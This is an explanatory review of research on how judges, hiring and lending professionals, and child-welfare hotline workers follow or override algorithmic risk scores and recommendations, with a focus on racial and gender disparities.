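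The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The data cover less than three months before the reform, and only 16% of cases involved Black defendants. The estimates by race also come from comparing risk levels over time, so they may include some effect of making judges consider those levels. Albright's 2025 version omits the race analysis, which has therefore been revised less than the estimate for borderline cases, which fell from 50% in the 2024 draft to 30–40%. The omission does not show that the race analysis was wrong.

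### Political cover for mistakes

Albright argues that the overall rise happened because a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases somebody who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody finds out if a judge jails somebody who would have behaved well. Kentucky's judges are elected, so they have a reason to err on the side of jail.

In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

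*p* × *m* > *q* × *d*

Here *p* is the chance of misconduct if the judge is lenient, and *m* is the harm to the judge from the criticism that would follow. *q* is the chance that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail, and *d* is the harm to the judge from detaining somebody. Suppose *p* is 10%, *m* is 100, *q* is 50% and *d* is 15. The expected harm to the judge is 10 for leniency and 7.5 for money bail, so the judge requires money bail. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature and *m* falls to 60, the expected harm from leniency falls to 6, and the judge grants lenient bail even though the estimate of the defendant's risk is still 10%.

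Evidence from elsewhere fits this account. Albright notes that judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in a draft of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found a similar puzzle in Virginia, which introduced a risk tool to allow longer sentences for sex offenders with high scores, but saw sex offenders' sentences fall overall. They suggest that a low score protected judges politically. Many judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for the judge than detaining someone who would not have.

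None of this directly tests why recommendations influence judges. The Kentucky results count against the idea that recommendations work only by informing judges, but respect for the legislature's wishes, or a dislike of having to give a reason for an override, could also explain the results. State law backed the recommendation, and one from a software company might have had less effect.

### Gaps within and between judges

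A statewide racial gap can arise even if every judge treats Black and white defendants identically. Suppose two judges each see up to 2,000 defendants, all with the same score and the same recommendation for lenient bail. One judge follows the recommendation 60% of the time and the other 40%, regardless of race.

| | White defendants given lenient bail | Black defendants given lenient bail |
|---|---|---|
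| Judge who follows it more often | 540 of 900 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Judge who follows it less often | 200 of 500 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Both judges together | 740 of 1,400 (53%) | 260 of 600 (43%) |

Each judge follows the recommendation equally often regardless of race, but their combined decisions show a gap of nearly 10 points because most of the Black defendants come before the judge who follows it less. This is a gap between judges, whereas a gap within judges exists when the same judge follows the recommendation more often for one group.

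Kentucky's gap came mainly from differences between judges. In more than half of the state's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a handful the share was above 30%. When Albright compared defendants who had the same judge, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank from about 8 percentage points to about 2 and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. For each additional 10 percentage points in the Black share of a judge's defendants, the judge's use of lenient bail rose by about 4 points less. In an earlier study of the reform, Megan Stevenson similarly found that the change in racial disparity disappeared when she compared defendants within the same courts.

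Some judges may have treated Black defendants worse than white ones, but the remaining 2 points are weak evidence that any did. The figures of 17.5 and 9.4 do not show how a typical Kentucky judge reacted to a defendant's race.

### Whether the Kentucky gap is prejudice

A judge who is equally strict with every defendant is not treating individuals worse because of their race, but race could still be the reason for the strictness. Albright suggests that judges may expect less political cover in more racially mixed places. If voters there object more strongly to lenient bail because they associate it with Black defendants, and judges respond to those voters, then racial attitudes are causing the gap. White defendants in the same courts would also face stricter decisions because of those attitudes, so comparing Black and white defendants before the same judge would not reveal the effect.

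The relationship between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants may have a more innocent explanation. Counties with many Black defendants also tend to be larger, and urban judges may differ from rural ones in many ways. Albright collected data on judges' experience, race and gender, whether their elections were contested, local crime rates, and past misconduct by defendants they had released. These factors did not explain away the relationship, but it lost statistical significance once Albright accounted for whether the county had fewer than 50,000 people. The data therefore cannot clearly separate the effect of racial makeup from that of an urban setting.

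Judges who move between counties could provide better evidence on the gaps between judges. If they became stricter after moving to a county with more Black defendants but a similar size and crime rate, racial makeup would be a more plausible cause. But judges in Kentucky usually stay in the same county.

Prejudice in individual judges is easier to test, by giving them files that differ only in the defendant's apparent race, as experiments on selective adherence do. Kentucky may also offer a natural test, because the forms available to judges there used to state each defendant's race and no longer do. If the racial gap in individual judges' decisions narrowed when the forms changed, that would suggest race had influenced those decisions, though a defendant's name can still hint at race.

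Researchers can also test for bias by comparing misconduct among released defendants. A judge who holds Black defendants to a stricter standard will release them only when they seem especially safe, so the riskiest Black defendants the judge releases should commit less misconduct than the riskiest white ones. Researchers have to compare these borderline cases rather than group averages. If most white defendants are very low risk, released white defendants will have a low average rate of misconduct even when the judge is more lenient toward white defendants in borderline cases.

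### Leniency to young defendants in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, to divert low-risk offenders from jail or prison. The guidelines recommended diversion for offenders who scored below a cut-off, but judges made the final decision and diverted fewer than half of them.

The score influenced sentences. Stevenson and Doleac found that offenders just inside the cut-off for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Overall, judges sent no fewer people to jail or prison, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

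Age helps explain why. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. Judges therefore tended to be lenient with people the tool rated as risky. Stevenson and Doleac compared the tool's actual effect on young defendants with its effect in a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation.

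| Effect on young defendants, relative to older ones | With judges' discretion | If judges had always followed the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of going to jail or prison | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
| Sentence length | 12% longer | 53% longer |

The tool led to worse outcomes for young defendants, but much less so than it would have if judges had never overridden it. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, describe the judges' departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". They also report that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall, so while judges' overrides favored the young, they increased incarceration for others.

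Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies, including studies of bail, mistook such leniency for bad prediction. Their concern is fair, but leniency does not explain the findings of Angelova and colleagues, which held within age groups.

### Race in Virginia

Virginia's judges also departed from the risk scores in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants. In the *Online Appendix* to their published paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) compared the sentences of people with the same risk score, accounting for sex, marital status and employment. They then narrowed the comparison to people for whom the guidelines recommended the same sentence, and finally to those who also had the same judge. The percentages below are calculated from their estimates.

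| Sentence compared with others at the same score | Same score | Same guideline sentence too | Same judge too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 27% longer | 15% longer | 12% longer |
| Young defendants | 25% shorter | 24% shorter | 23% shorter |

In Virginia, unlike in Kentucky, most of the racial difference that remained after accounting for the guidelines was between defendants with the same judge. But Albright measured how much a recommendation changed the racial gap, whereas the Virginia figures describe the gap itself in the two years after the state adopted its tool.

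A gap between groups in the same judge's decisions is stronger evidence of prejudice, but not proof. Defendants with the same score and guideline sentence can differ in the details of the crime, the quality of their lawyers or the deals that prosecutors offer them. Some of those differences may reflect prejudice by someone other than the judge.

The tool itself does not appear to have measurably widened the racial gap. The 2019 draft found no evidence that the gap changed statewide. It did find that the gap grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges there sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same scores. The abstract of the published version does not mention race. In posts about the paper's acceptance, Stevenson (2024) wrote that the tool had no impact on racial disparities, probably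 because judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly.

These findings are compatible. Judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than their scores alone would predict, but they had also done so before they had any scores. Over seven years, the longest period the appendix covers, the estimates are consistent with anything from a 3% fall to a 12% rise in Black defendants' sentences relative to other defendants'. The increase in the most responsive courts is worth taking seriously, but it should count for less than the statewide result because it comes from a subset of courts.

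### An open aim or a prejudice

The statistics on age and race both show that judges gave one group shorter sentences than another group with the same scores. An older defendant could even claim prejudice, defined here as worse treatment because of group membership. The two cases differ in the reason a judge could give for the disparity.

A judge can say in open court that a 19-year-old deserves a shorter sentence because young people are less mature. Maturity bears on blame, which sentencing is supposed to take into account, and a higher court or a legislature can accept or reject that reason. No judge could cite a defendant's race in the same way, because race has no bearing on blame and the law forbids its use.

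Judges can also apply an openly stated aim unequally. If they shortened sentences for young white defendants but treated young Black defendants as adults, leniency to the young would be a cover for prejudice. A court could check for this by comparing how much judges reduce sentences for youth across racial groups. It could also ask judges to state their aims before they see any cases, since a reason given afterwards can be made to fit almost any decision.

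### Racial gaps with and without overrides

Removing overrides would affect racial gaps differently from place to place. In Kentucky, following every recommendation would have cut the gap in lenient bail from 9.3 percentage points to 3.3. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, it would have narrowed the gap for most judges but widened it for the rest. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 simulations suggested that full compliance might have slightly increased racial disparities because Black defendants had higher scores, though this result was not robust.

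There is still little research on this question. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of risk tools in criminal courts and concluded that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They found that judges often override the tools and that there is little evidence about when overrides improve or worsen decisions. Albright's estimate for Kentucky is large by comparison, perhaps because the legislature was openly asking judges to change their practice.

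## How reviewers treat fair and biased recommendations in experiments

The courts in Kentucky and Virginia each used a single tool whose fairness was open to dispute. When a judge departs from such a tool more often for one group, the judge may be prejudiced or may be correcting the tool's mistakes. An experimenter can build two versions of a tool, one that ignores gender or race and one that uses it, and assign them to reviewers at random. If reviewers choose differently with the two versions, the difference comes from the tool. The experimenter can also have some people decide without a tool, which provides a baseline that courts and employers seldom have.

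### Recognising selective adherence

Selective adherence means following a recommendation only when it fits one's own view or stereotype. Automation bias and algorithm aversion, by contrast, do not depend on what the tool recommends.

It is harder to detect than it sounds. Suppose four reviewers choose between a man and a woman for a series of jobs, and each would choose the man 60% of the time without a tool. The table shows how often each chooses the man once a tool makes recommendations.

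| Reviewer | Tool recommends the man | Tool recommends the woman | Follows recommendations for men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defers to the tool | 95% | 5% | 95% / 95% |
| Ignores the tool | 60% | 60% | 60% / 40% |
| Gives the tool some weight | 75% | 45% | 75% / 55% |
| Gives it more weight when it favours men | 80% | 55% | 80% / 45% |

Every reviewer except the deferential one follows recommendations for men more often than recommendations for women. This includes the reviewer who never looks at the tool, who prefers men and so agrees with the tool more often when it recommends one. Only the reviewer in the bottom row uses the tool selectively, moving 20 points towards it when it recommends the man and 5 points when it recommends the woman. A researcher cannot detect this from follow rates alone, and also needs to know what people choose without the tool.

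### Hiring and lending with a fair or a biased tool

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment that allows this comparison. They ran it for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The Centre published their fuller account, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

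The applicants were real people, 528 members of the public in the two countries. In February 2023, they spent five minutes adding up sets of four small numbers, and solved 61 sums on average. They also decided how much they would repay on a loan of 100 points, which they would invest and turn into 300. They could return anything from nothing to the full 300, and the average repayment was 108.

The researchers used these results to train tools that predicted who would do well. The "fair" tools used age, education, income and an "interview score" for motivation and self-confidence. The biased tools also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. "Fair" here means only that the tool did not use gender or nationality. It could still rate women lower if, for example, it gave higher ratings to people with higher incomes and women earned less.

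That summer, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The researchers randomly assigned 460 people to decide alone, 474 to have a fair tool and 477 to have a biased one. The tools gave each applicant an overall grade, in effect recommending the one with the higher grade. The researchers told reviewers which kind of tool they had, and told those with a biased one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

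One of each professional's choices counted for real payment. In the hiring version, professionals earned four points for every sum their chosen applicant had solved, minus a 100-point wage that went to the applicant. Since 100 points were worth €4.30, hiring somebody who had solved 50 sums instead of 60 cost the professional €1.72. Bankers earned whatever their borrower repaid.

Before choosing, the professionals rated the importance of each characteristic and said which kind of applicant they favoured. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and 10% said the same of nationality. Overall, 51% preferred men and 60% preferred Germans, although Italians tended to prefer Italians. The researchers could then compare these stated preferences with the professionals' later choices.

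### What the professionals chose

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the unit behind the study, stresses that reviewers were just as likely to follow a biased tool as a fair one. Reviewers hardly followed either tool, so this result doesn't show blind trust in machines. Even when one applicant's grade was two levels above the other's, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

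The researchers had predicted that people would follow the fair tool more. Reviewers also rated the two kinds of tool as equally fair in a questionnaire afterwards, even though they had read a plain description of the one they were using. The description may have made little impression. Some reviewers may also have guessed that a tool with more information would predict better, in which case their wish to earn money would have conflicted with their wish to be fair.

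The tools did predict better than the professionals, as the table shows.

| Average result | No tool | Fair tool | Biased tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved by the people hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the people the tool recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Points repaid by the people lent to | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the people the tool recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

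Professionals did about as well as they would have by picking applicants at random, and having a tool did not help. The tools' advantage may be exaggerated, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same pool of applicants. On these figures, ignoring the tools cost the average reviewer only 22 to 84 cents.

After controlling for applicants' other characteristics, the researchers found that professionals working without a tool tended to choose women over men and Germans over Italians. However, bankers showed no clear preference by gender or nationality, and Italian professionals did not favour Germans.

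With the fair tool, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans persisted, particularly among German reviewers. It is not obvious why blindness to gender worked when blindness to nationality did not. The fair tool had a modest effect in any case, because reviewers paid so little attention to it.

The biased tool clearly shifted choices towards men and Germans, but it is less clear how far women ended up behind men. The 2024 paper reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The detailed results in the 2025 report support a slightly weaker conclusion, that the tool reduced an existing bias against men, with a clear reversal among male reviewers. In those results, the tool's grades for gender had only a marginal influence of their own. The evidence that the tool harmed Italians is firmer, because its grades for nationality did influence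 choices.

### Whether reviewers bent the fair tool to their own preferences

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that reviewers overrode the fair tool to favour the applicants they preferred, and followed the biased tool more often when it agreed with them. Both are true, but they would also be true of reviewers who never looked at the tool, like the one in the second row of the first table. Comparing reviewers with the professionals who decided alone is a better test.

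People with a stronger stated preference for women chose women more often, and this increase was much the same with no tool, a fair tool or a biased one. The researchers found the same for nationality, but no clear pattern of change for age, education, income or interview score.

Some invented figures show what this means. The table gives the chance that two professionals will choose the woman from a pair.

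| | No tool | Fair tool | Biased tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional who prefers women | 60% | 58% | 55% |
| Professional who prefers men | 44% | 42% | 39% |
| Average of the two | 52% | 50% | 47% |

Each tool moves both professionals by the same amount, so they stay 16 points apart. The fair tool brings the average to exactly 50%, which eliminates the disparity between men and women. But a woman's chance still depends heavily on which professional reviews her application, because the two professionals' prejudices cancel out only in the average.

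The study is therefore good evidence that people's preferences persist when a fair tool is introduced, but weak evidence of selective adherence. If reviewers had given the tools more weight when they agreed with the recommendations, stated preferences should have had a different effect in the groups with tools. However, the biased tool moved male reviewers towards men more than it moved female reviewers, which does point towards selective adherence. For nationality, the 2025 report by Gaudeul and colleagues is inconsistent, with a larger change among Italian reviewers described in one passage and a stronger influence on Germans in another.

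The same comparison is relevant to the concern that even a fair tool could make discrimination worse. The economist T. A. Khan argued in 2023 that a prejudiced employer with accurate information can discriminate more precisely. Suppose an employer will hire a woman only if she is at least two points better than the male candidate, and their true scores are 7 and 6. With an accurate tool, the employer sees a one-point difference and hires the man. Without it, the employer has to guess, and might hire the woman after mistakenly scoring her at 8 and him at 5.

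Errors can also hurt her. If she were truly three points better, the accurate tool would guarantee her the job, but a bad guess could lose it for her. Whether errors help or hurt women overall depends on how many fall just short of the employer's unfair standard.

Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign that a tool strengthened the effect of preferences, and they say this allays the concern. It does so only partly, because a tool can strengthen an employer's discrimination only if the employer uses its information, and these reviewers mostly didn't. The danger would be greater among reviewers who trusted the tool's predictions and then adjusted them.

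### What the results mean for each baseline

Review brought bias back, because the reviewers gave weight to gender and nationality, which the fair tool did not. Review also made the choices less accurate than the tool's alone. An employer with a similar tool has reason to hesitate before letting staff override it freely.

The fair tool removed the average gender gap that appeared when professionals decided alone. It did not change the nationality gap or how much individual preferences influenced their decisions.

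The comparisons are reversed with the biased tool. Reviewers probably made the outcome much less biased than the tool alone would have, since its grades depended heavily on gender and reviewers mostly ignored them. But they discarded the tool's useful information along with its bias, rather than spotting the unfair recommendations, so their choices were no more accurate than before. Reviewers also chose fewer women and fewer Italians with the biased tool than with no tool. An employer who buys such a tool and relies on staff to correct it would leave those applicants worse off.

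### Stereotypes and uneven responses to advice

In a 2023 study, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested selective adherence more directly in the Netherlands. Their participants read a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias.

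In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This suggests that the problem lies in how people use advice and that replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not solve it. But a prejudiced person might judge teachers differently by ethnicity even without advice, so the result is stronger evidence of prejudice than of a special effect of advice.

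When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, they found no selective adherence. They suggest that officials were more alert after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results when investigating families who received childcare benefits. This is plausible, but the civil servants might have behaved the same way without the scandal, because of their training or a suspicion about what the experiment was testing. The result is consistent with the weak evidence of selective adherence among the hiring and banking professionals.

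In earlier experiments, published in 2019, the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people online to predict the risk that American defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and showed only some of them a risk score. Seeing the scores led people to make higher predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. Because some participants saw no scores, opinions that people would have acted on anyway cannot explain this effect. The participants still predicted less accurately than the tool, as the professionals in Italy and Germany later did. However, they were not judges, and their answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail.

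### Screening résumés with racially biased recommendations

In a more recent American experiment, people followed biased recommendations very closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, half of them high-status and half low-status.

Participants saw five résumés at a time and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth had experience in a different occupation, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked that person. All the candidates were men, and the résumés signalled race through names and membership of groups such as an Asian student union.

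Rejecting the unqualified candidate left four people for three places, so participants had to leave out one more. Leaving out a non-White candidate produced a White majority, which would happen half the time if they chose at random.

Each participant did the task once without recommendations and then three times with them. One set of recommendations treated the groups equally, one was moderately biased and one completely biased. The researchers wrote the recommendations and presented them as the work of an AI system. For the moderately biased set, they copied the rates at which three real language models had favoured White candidates, and reversed those rates for some participants. The table shows how often the recommendations favoured White candidates and how often participants chose a White majority.

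| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI / people | Low-status jobs: AI / people |
|---|---|---|
| None | – / 49.3% | – / 41.4% |
| Equal | 50% / 48.8% | 50% / 53.7% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 73.7% / 75.0% | 76.5% / 70.4% |
| Moderately favour others | 26.3% / 25.0% | 23.5% / 22.7% |
| Recommend only White candidates | 100% / 90.4% | 100% / 84.8% |
| Recommend only others | 0% / 9.3% | 0% / 13.8% |

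When the bias was moderate, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the recommendations. They resisted slightly when the bias was total. The direction of the bias hardly mattered, and people who had shown no racial preference on their own adopted the tool's. This pattern is much closer to automation bias than to selective adherence.

The headline of University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes the result fairly, but the experiment's design made it easy for participants to mirror the tool. The four real candidates were about equally good, so participants gave up nothing in quality by following its recommendation. Using a recommendation to break a tie is sensible if one trusts the tool, and the researchers had not told participants that it was biased. The harm appears only when many such choices all go the same way,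 and a participant who saw four sets of résumés could easily miss that pattern. The experiment does not show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because a tool recommended someone else.

Participants who thought little of the recommendations could still be influenced by them. Those who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to choose a White majority for high-status jobs when the tool recommended only non-White candidates. People who said the recommendations were unimportant to them changed their choices by only 4% when total bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest this is because stereotypical bias is easier to notice. These results are tentative because they were exploratory and people gave their opinions after making their choices.

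The evidence for one possible remedy also calls for caution. Participants who first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that many employers use in bias training, were about 13% more likely to make choices that ran against stereotypes. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Test scores did not predict participants' choices.

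The level of bias in the experiment may also be out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how 14 language models treated matched job applications that differed in the applicant's apparent race. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no gap or a gap of at most 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants. The measures differ, but these gaps look far smaller than a split of 74 to 26. If reviewers copy whatever bias a tool has, newer tools may lead them to do less harm, and some of that harm would fall on White applicants.

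### Why some reviewers defer and others resist

Reviewers in the European experiment chose the tool's strongly favoured applicant 55% of the time. In the American experiment, up to 90% of reviewers chose in line with a completely biased tool. Chance would have produced 50% in both, so the American tool had much more influence.

The most likely reason is that the American participants had little else to base a choice on. Their candidates were equally qualified by design, and the participants had no racial preference on average when they chose alone. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and other respects, and had just written down which of these they cared about. The researchers then showed them a table of their own preferences. Somebody who has just said that education matters most may feel bound to choose the better-educated applicant, whatever a tool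 recommends. If so, a tool has the most influence when candidates are nearly tied, as they are in many hiring decisions.

Time pressure probably contributed, since the Americans had under a minute for each résumé. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews research indicating that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely on a tool too much, while having to answer to others makes them rely on it less. The Americans also received the same fee whomever they picked, whereas the Europeans' pay depended on their choices, which may have made the Europeans keener to trust their own judgement. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the Europeans, participants said they could assess individual cases better than an AI and doubted that it could judge an interview. Their results in the experiment did little to justify this confidence, but they had received no feedback.

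Knowing about the bias is a less convincing explanation. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Alexandra Sach, with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on recommendations after noticing bias in them. That could explain why the Europeans resisted the biased tool, which the researchers had warned them about, but not why they resisted the fair one just as much.

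Professional experience may also matter, but the evidence is limited. The Europeans worked in hiring or banking, while the Americans were members of the public. But among the Americans, hiring experience made no clear difference to how they responded to the tool.

Reviewers may also resist an algorithm's recommendations because they have to live with the consequences. BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys on managers who rated staff with an algorithm's help. When managers could choose whether to follow the algorithm, their wish to protect working relationships brought back the bias the algorithm was supposed to remove. The study's title, *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*, suggests that they resisted harsh ratings in particular. Managers have to face the employees they rate,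 whereas participants in the hiring experiments never met the applicants they turned down.

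## Child protection, where reviewers reduced disparities

In the hiring experiments, reviewers had few facts about an applicant that the tool lacked. Workers on child abuse hotlines usually have more such facts. When a teacher, nurse or relative reports possible abuse or neglect, the workers decide whether to send an investigator to the family. In many American counties, they now see a risk score as they decide.

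An investigation can protect a child from serious harm, but it can also be intrusive and frightening for a family that has done nothing wrong. American agencies investigate Black children more often than white children. That disparity would be warranted if Black children were in more danger, but not if officials and people who report abuse were quicker to suspect Black parents.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. One of its models estimates the chance that the agency will remove a child from home within two years if it investigates. Another estimates the chance that somebody will report the child again if the agency does not investigate. Each model produces a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the family. The first version used county records on past child welfare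 cases, crime, mental health and public benefits.

For most families the tool gives a score and no recommendation. But a removal score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory" flag, and a worker then needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

### Wrong scores on the screen

After the launch, the county found that the tool had been reading some facts about families as zero, so workers had often seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this glitch to study whether workers followed the tool when it was wrong. They compared the score on the screen with the score the tool should have shown.

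The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* covers 10,946 referrals (reports to the hotline) after the launch. The displayed score was too low for 53% of them, too high for 24% and correct for 22%. Most of the errors were small.

The workers couldn't see the error, because the screen showed a score without the facts behind it. If they had followed the score alone, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was. But when the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of families whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. Among the families they investigated, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose score should have been higher and 15% of the others.

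A worker who sees a score of 12 but treats the family as if it had scored 18 must have learned about the danger from another source, so the glitch is evidence that workers had private information. They may have got it from the call itself or from the county's database, which they could search and which still held the correct facts. The facts in the database were private information only because the tool had misread them, so part of the result shows that workers can catch a malfunction, not that they know more than a working tool.

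The 2022 version has some evidence that workers noticed risks that even a working tool would have missed. Among families whose correct scores were the same, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score had been too low. Once investigated, these families also had 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. The correct score can't explain either difference.

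The under-scored families may have been riskier because the glitch did not affect families at random, but workers still had to recognise the risk. More troublingly, investigations may have affected the "correct" scores. The researchers calculated these later, when some facts on file had changed, such as who the suspected abuser was. An investigation could have prompted such a change and raised the recalculated score. De-Arteaga and her colleagues think these changes had little effect.

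Workers did less well with flags that appeared by mistake. In the 2020 analysis, they investigated 57% of cases flagged in error, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. The difference is modest, and the 2022 version found only 41 referrals with a mistaken flag. It also found hints of automation bias, since workers seemed more likely to investigate mistakenly flagged families than similar families without a flag. Having to ask a supervisor may have discouraged workers from overriding the flag.

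### The Black-white gap in Allegheny County

De-Arteaga and her colleagues then compared referrals that included a Black child with all other referrals. To estimate the results of using the tool alone, they counted the highest-scoring families as investigated until the overall investigation rate matched the workers' rate.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the same county but counted children instead of referrals. They compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They initially reported that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 20 percentage points under the rule and 9 under the workers. After the county sent them better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child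 Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, corrected the gaps to 17.9 and 7.1 points, which are the figures in the table.

| Share investigated | Referrals with a Black child / other referrals | Gap | Black children / white children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% / 59% | 9 points | 50.5% / 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% / 53% | 9 points | 50.2% / 43.1% | 7.1 points |
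| Tool alone (estimated) | 66% / 51% | 15 points | 67.9% / 50.0% | 17.9 points |

In both studies, the gap in workers' decisions was much smaller than the tool alone would have produced, but about the same as before the county had a tool. Reviewers prevented the tool from widening the gap, but the existing gap remained, so whether they "reduced disparities" depends on the baseline.

The 17.9-point figure needs some care because the tool-only rule would have selected more children than the workers did. On the corrected data, it would have led to investigations of 59% of Black and white children combined, while the workers investigated 47%. But the tool also produced a gap under a stricter rule that selected only the 27% of these children it flagged as "mandatory". It flagged 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. The tool's gap was therefore wider than the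 workers' both when it selected more children than they did and when it selected fewer.

The pattern for poverty was similar. With the tool, workers investigated 58% of referrals from poorer neighbourhoods and 57% of the rest. If they had followed the tool alone, they would have investigated 65% and 54%.

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 hotline workers and supervisors. The workers said they weighed everything they knew about a family and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of the research, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If Black parents are more likely to have old convictions,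 ignoring those convictions would reduce the racial disparity even if nobody considered race.

This explanation is plausible, but the interviews do not test it. They took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers had shown the workers figures on racial disparities before asking how they tried to be fair.

### Whether a smaller gap means better decisions

The racial gap was smaller in workers' decisions than in the tool's because Black children tended to have higher scores, and workers gave the score less weight than a strict cut-off would. Workers did not narrow the gap by going easier on Black families. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that at the same score, they were more likely to investigate a referral with a Black child, both before and after the tool's launch. They also responded to higher scores in much the same way for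 both racial groups.

Both good judgement and carelessness can reduce a disparity. Suppose the workers had applied the 15-or-more rule to a random 40% of children and decided the rest by lottery. The gap would have shrunk from 17.9 points to about 7.2, almost exactly what they achieved. A lottery for every child would have eliminated the gap, but it would also have left many children in danger and sent investigators to many safe homes.

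Reviewers can narrow a disparity without making more accurate decisions, so assessing accuracy requires evidence about what happened to the children. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency removed the child within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if neither happened. In the original data, the tool's accuracy was 51.0% and the workers' was 46.5%. In the corrected data, the workers' accuracy was 50.4% and the tool's was 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate.

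More data would not fully solve the problem, because the measure depends on other people's decisions. If neighbours report Black families too readily, or officials remove Black children too readily, a biased decision to investigate can look accurate. An investigation can also lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened.

The glitch gives better evidence that workers were not choosing at random, since the under-scored families they investigated more often also received services more often, although the same agency decided who received services. Workers also showed signs of inconsistency. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a case study of a child abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to investigate families with the same score.

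### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. They measured harm with hospital records, which do not depend on the child protection agency's own decisions.

Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. About half of the families, chosen at random, had a score available. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would remove the child within two years. It mainly summarised the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation. Workers did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they wrote it down in 73% of the cases where it was available.

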